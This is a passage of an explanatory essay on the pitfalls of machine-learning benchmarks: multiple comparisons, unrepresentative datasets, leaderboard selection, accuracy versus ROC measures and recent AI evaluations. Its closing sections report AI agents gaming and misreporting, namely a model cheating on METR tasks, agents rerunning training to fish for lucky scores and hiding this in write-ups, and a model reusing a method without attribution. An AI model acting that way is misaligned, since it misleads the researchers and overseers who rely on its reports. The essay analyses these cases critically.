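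Salzberg gave a statistical reason for the same policy. Suppose that 100 groups compare algorithms A and B, which are equally good on average, and every group uses a correct test. About five groups will find a significant difference at the 5% level, and about one will at the 1% level. The groups that find a difference publish, and the others move on to something else. The calculation treats the experiments as independent, which Salzberg admitted is a simplification. Groups that use the same data will tend to find the same false differences.

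How much this distorts the literature depends on how often new algorithms are really better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons involve a real difference, and the tests detect half of these. The tests will also find a difference in 5% of the other 900. If journals print only significant results, readers see 50 true findings and 45 false ones and can't tell them apart. If journals printed all 1,000 results, readers could at least see that the 95 significant ones are only about twice the 50 that chance alone would produce.

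In drug research, a second team can test a claim on new patients, but a benchmark is usually static, so repeating the experiment exactly will give the same result, including any luck in it. Salzberg argued that splitting the same examples differently does not help either, because only new data can show whether the finding was due to chance. Prechelt's rules therefore help researchers catch mistakes and omissions in an experiment, but they cannot show that its conclusion holds beyond the examples used.

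Familiarity with the data adds to the problem. Salzberg cites a 1993 study in which Robert Holte collected published results for 16 datasets and found as many as 75 different accuracy figures for some of them. People who know the datasets will design algorithms that cope with particular difficulties in the data, such as missing values, even if they don't mean to. An older algorithm may also have been adjusted many times on the same public data, so nobody can count the attempts behind its score.

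### Is the repository a sample of anything?

Most of these datasets came from the repository at Irvine, which also supplied Kohavi's real datasets and nearly all of Prechelt's. Statistical conclusions apply to the population the sample came from, and Salzberg argued that here the population is the repository itself. Holte had shown that rules using a single attribute do well on most of the commonly used datasets, which suggests that many of them are easier than the problems people meet in practice.

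Drummond and Japkowicz add in *Warning* that the examples within a dataset may not be a random sample either. In the repository's data on DNA splice junctions (the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene), half the examples are boundaries. In real DNA, the ratio of boundaries to non-boundaries is more like 1 to 20. *Proben1* includes this problem as "gene", also with half its examples at boundaries.

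This limits Demšar's tests too. They treat each dataset as one measurement, so a significant result supports a claim about problems like those in the collection, and nobody knows how to describe that population. Salzberg still wanted to keep the repository because it lets researchers check each other's published results and test new ideas quickly. He also thought it would become more representative as people added to it.

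### New test sets for old benchmarks

It was not clear that researchers had fitted their algorithms to the shared datasets. Drummond and Japkowicz wrote their paper as a debate, in which the defender of benchmarks asks whether an algorithm that does well on 30 different datasets can be overfitting all of them. They called this an open empirical question. The most direct way to answer it is to collect a new test set in the same way as the old one.

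Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on new data in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers had been reporting results on the same test images for years. The team gathered 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test images.

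Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The pattern of the results fits that explanation better than the overfitting that Salzberg feared. If researchers had gained accuracy by fitting the old test set, each one-point gain on the old images would have come with a gain of less than one point on the new ones. Instead, it came with a gain of about 1.1 points. The ranking of the classifiers also stayed largely the same, though some that were close together changed places.

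Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the 11.7-point drop to a form of selection bias. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of human workers who agreed that an image fitted its label. With only a few workers per image, some images reached a high share by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points unexplained.

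Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part hidden. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, they also reported little evidence of substantial overfitting to the visible part.

The size of the test set explains much of the difference between Salzberg's fears and these results. Suppose a field tries 1,000 equally good classifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best score will be about 1.4 standard errors too high on average. On ImageNet's usual 50,000 test images, a classifier with 75% accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points, so the inflation is less than 0.3 points. On the 53 test splinters of the glass problem, with 90% accuracy, it is almost 6 points. (Researchers who repeatedly adjust one classifier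 according to its test score could do worse than this calculation suggests.)

A different problem with language models is that their training text, which comes largely from the internet, may include the test questions. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions in the style of a popular set of school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time lost little.

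### Leaderboards and private trials

A leaderboard can avoid a static test set by collecting new questions all the time. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model that leads by d points should win a share

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points 64%. By July 2026, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, the site's text leaderboard had 374 models.

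Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' votes, was unfair. A few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The companies whose models appeared most often also collected the most data on what visitors ask and prefer, which they could use in training.

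The site's operators replied that private testing was open to every developer, that they had announced the policy a year earlier, and that votes after release would correct any score inflated by luck. They also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulation treated the versions as equally good, when a company may be finding out which one people prefer.

A rough calculation partly supports both sides. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 13 points too high, which is enough to change the order in a close ranking but adds less than 2 percentage points to the share of wins. New votes would remove this error. But if the versions really differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a company that identifies the best of 27 gains about 40 points over one that submits a single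 version, and new votes would not remove that lead. Unequal tuning gives the same advantage in an ordinary comparison. Whether it is unfair depends on whether the ranking is meant to describe the released models or the companies' methods.

The Llama 4 result also had a simpler fault, which was that the version that reached second place was an experimental one adjusted to please voters, and Meta's public release later came in around thirtieth. No statistical test would have caught this, but it is covered by Prechelt's rule that authors should give each variant of an algorithm its own name, which helps readers avoid mistaking one variant's score for another's.

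Close rankings are fragile even without private trials. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a tiny share of the votes can change which model comes first.

### When accuracy is the wrong measure

A benchmark can also rank algorithms correctly by a measure that its users should not care about. On the splice-junction data, for example, a hypothetical classifier A might find 98% of the boundaries and correctly reject 90% of the other positions, while a hypothetical classifier B finds 85% and correctly rejects 99%.

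| | Benchmark (1 to 1) | Real DNA (1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy of B | 92.0% | 98.3% |
| Always answering "no boundary" | 50.0% | 95.2% |

The ranking reverses on real DNA, where classifier A is less accurate than a rule that never predicts a boundary. In 2,100 positions that include 100 boundaries, A misses 2 boundaries and raises 200 false alarms, while B misses 15 and raises 20. A is still the better choice if missing a boundary is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

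Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, therefore recommended comparing ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of boundaries found against the false-alarm rate as the classifier becomes more or less willing to report a boundary. If one classifier's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first classifier is at least as good whatever the costs of errors and the class proportions. A single classifier dominated all the others in this way on only one of their ten datasets from the repository.

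Many researchers switched to the area under the curve, which again summarizes performance in one number. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, found a serious flaw in it. The area amounts to averaging a classifier's losses over different possible misclassification costs, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. He compared this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights, and proposed a measure that uses the same weights for every classifier.

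*ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a summary of a discussion with Provost, lists arguments for accuracy. Everyone understands it, and it directly measures the decisions a classifier has to make in use. It also works for any number of classes, whereas ROC curves become awkward with three and even more so with the 19 soybean diseases in *Proben1*. According to the same summary, if nobody knows how serious each kind of error is, it is sensible to build classifiers that rank examples, so that users can set the threshold later. The arguments for accuracy are good reasons to report it when the errors are about equally serious and the test set has realistic class proportions, but they don't justify using it in the DNA example.

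### Ritual or safeguard

Drummond and Japkowicz complain more broadly that benchmarking has become a ritual. Researchers run cross-validation on many datasets from the repository, apply a t test and count wins and losses, and reviewers trust the conclusion because the researchers followed the usual steps. The more radical position in their debate, "Reform", is that such experiments can encourage delusion instead of preventing it. Showing that one algorithm beats another does not explain why. Researchers also stop studying qualities that are hard to measure. In the early days of machine learning, they cared a great deal about whether a human could understand a classifier, but interest declined, partly because nobody could measure how understandable a classifier was.

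The other position, "Revision", is that researchers should keep the tests but understand them better and use more varied data. Its strongest argument is that careful tests prevent wasted work. In language processing, brute-force statistical methods had overtaken systems built on appealing ideas about how people think, and without careful tests researchers would have gone on building systems based on those ideas.

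Years of competition on a single ImageNet test set produced gains that carried over to new images, which supports the defenders of shared benchmarks on that point. But a ranking that holds up on new images doesn't explain why one network is better, so the complaint about understanding remains unanswered. Prechelt valued benchmarks because they help people understand algorithms, and would presumably have agreed that a ranking is only a start.

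Japkowicz, in *Classifier Evaluation*, suggested that researchers had mostly ignored a decade of criticism because acting on it was inconvenient. Better methods take time to learn, and an author who adopts stricter standards alone may look worse than rivals. She proposed a division of labour like the one in drug development, where the people who design a drug typically do not run its trials. Some researchers would invent algorithms and be judged on their originality, while others would test published ones. This would remove the inventor's incentive to favour the new method, but evaluators who all use the same repository would still face Salzberg's problem.

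### Large gains and small ones

Most of these doubts concern small differences. The median lead of one percentage point that Christodoulou and colleagues found in medical imaging could easily come from chance, tuning or the choice of measure, but much larger gains need a different explanation.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In early 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Sampling error cannot explain this 66-point gain, because the standard error of the difference is about one point.

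Other factors contributed to the gain. The test included only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which lowered the first scores, and the later model had tools. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse also estimated that 29% of the official chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. These faults affect how to interpret a score of 74.2%, but the systems of 2026 can clearly answer many questions that those of early 2025 could not.

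Whether a test measures the right thing becomes more important as scores rise. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Simon Willison pointed out that the audit appeared the day before OpenAI released a family of models, the best of which scored 64.6% on the test, against 80% for a rival from Anthropic. The timing is a reason to examine the audit closely, but it doesn't make the audit wrong. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, so part of its score may be a poor measure of programming ability.

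A scoring rule can matter far more than sampling error. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
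| Count as success | more than 270 | beyond the reliable range |

METR would not rely on any of the three. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A model can rank high on benchmarks and still not be good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its own index of benchmark results.

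### When AI agents report their own experiments

AI agents can now run experiments on learning algorithms and write up the results, so the old reporting faults have a new source. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. The standard for comparison was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

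On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method also made training much slower, and with training time held about equal, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The test covers a single invention, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do on other research problems. It is still broader than most tests of AI research agents, which, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes, use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

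Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. This is selection bias, and their records show that they knew it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work.

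Owen and Bye could discount the inflated scores because they had the full record of every run. Someone reading only the write-ups could not have told how many attempts lay behind a score, and readers of the 40 neural network papers that Flexer criticised in 1996 had the same problem. An agent that can easily repeat an experiment can also make as many attempts by itself as Salzberg's 100 groups, and so can find an apparent gain by chance.

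Newer models did better, but not because they were more inventive. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method, without attribution. That method was probably in its training data, yet its score still fell short of the original result.
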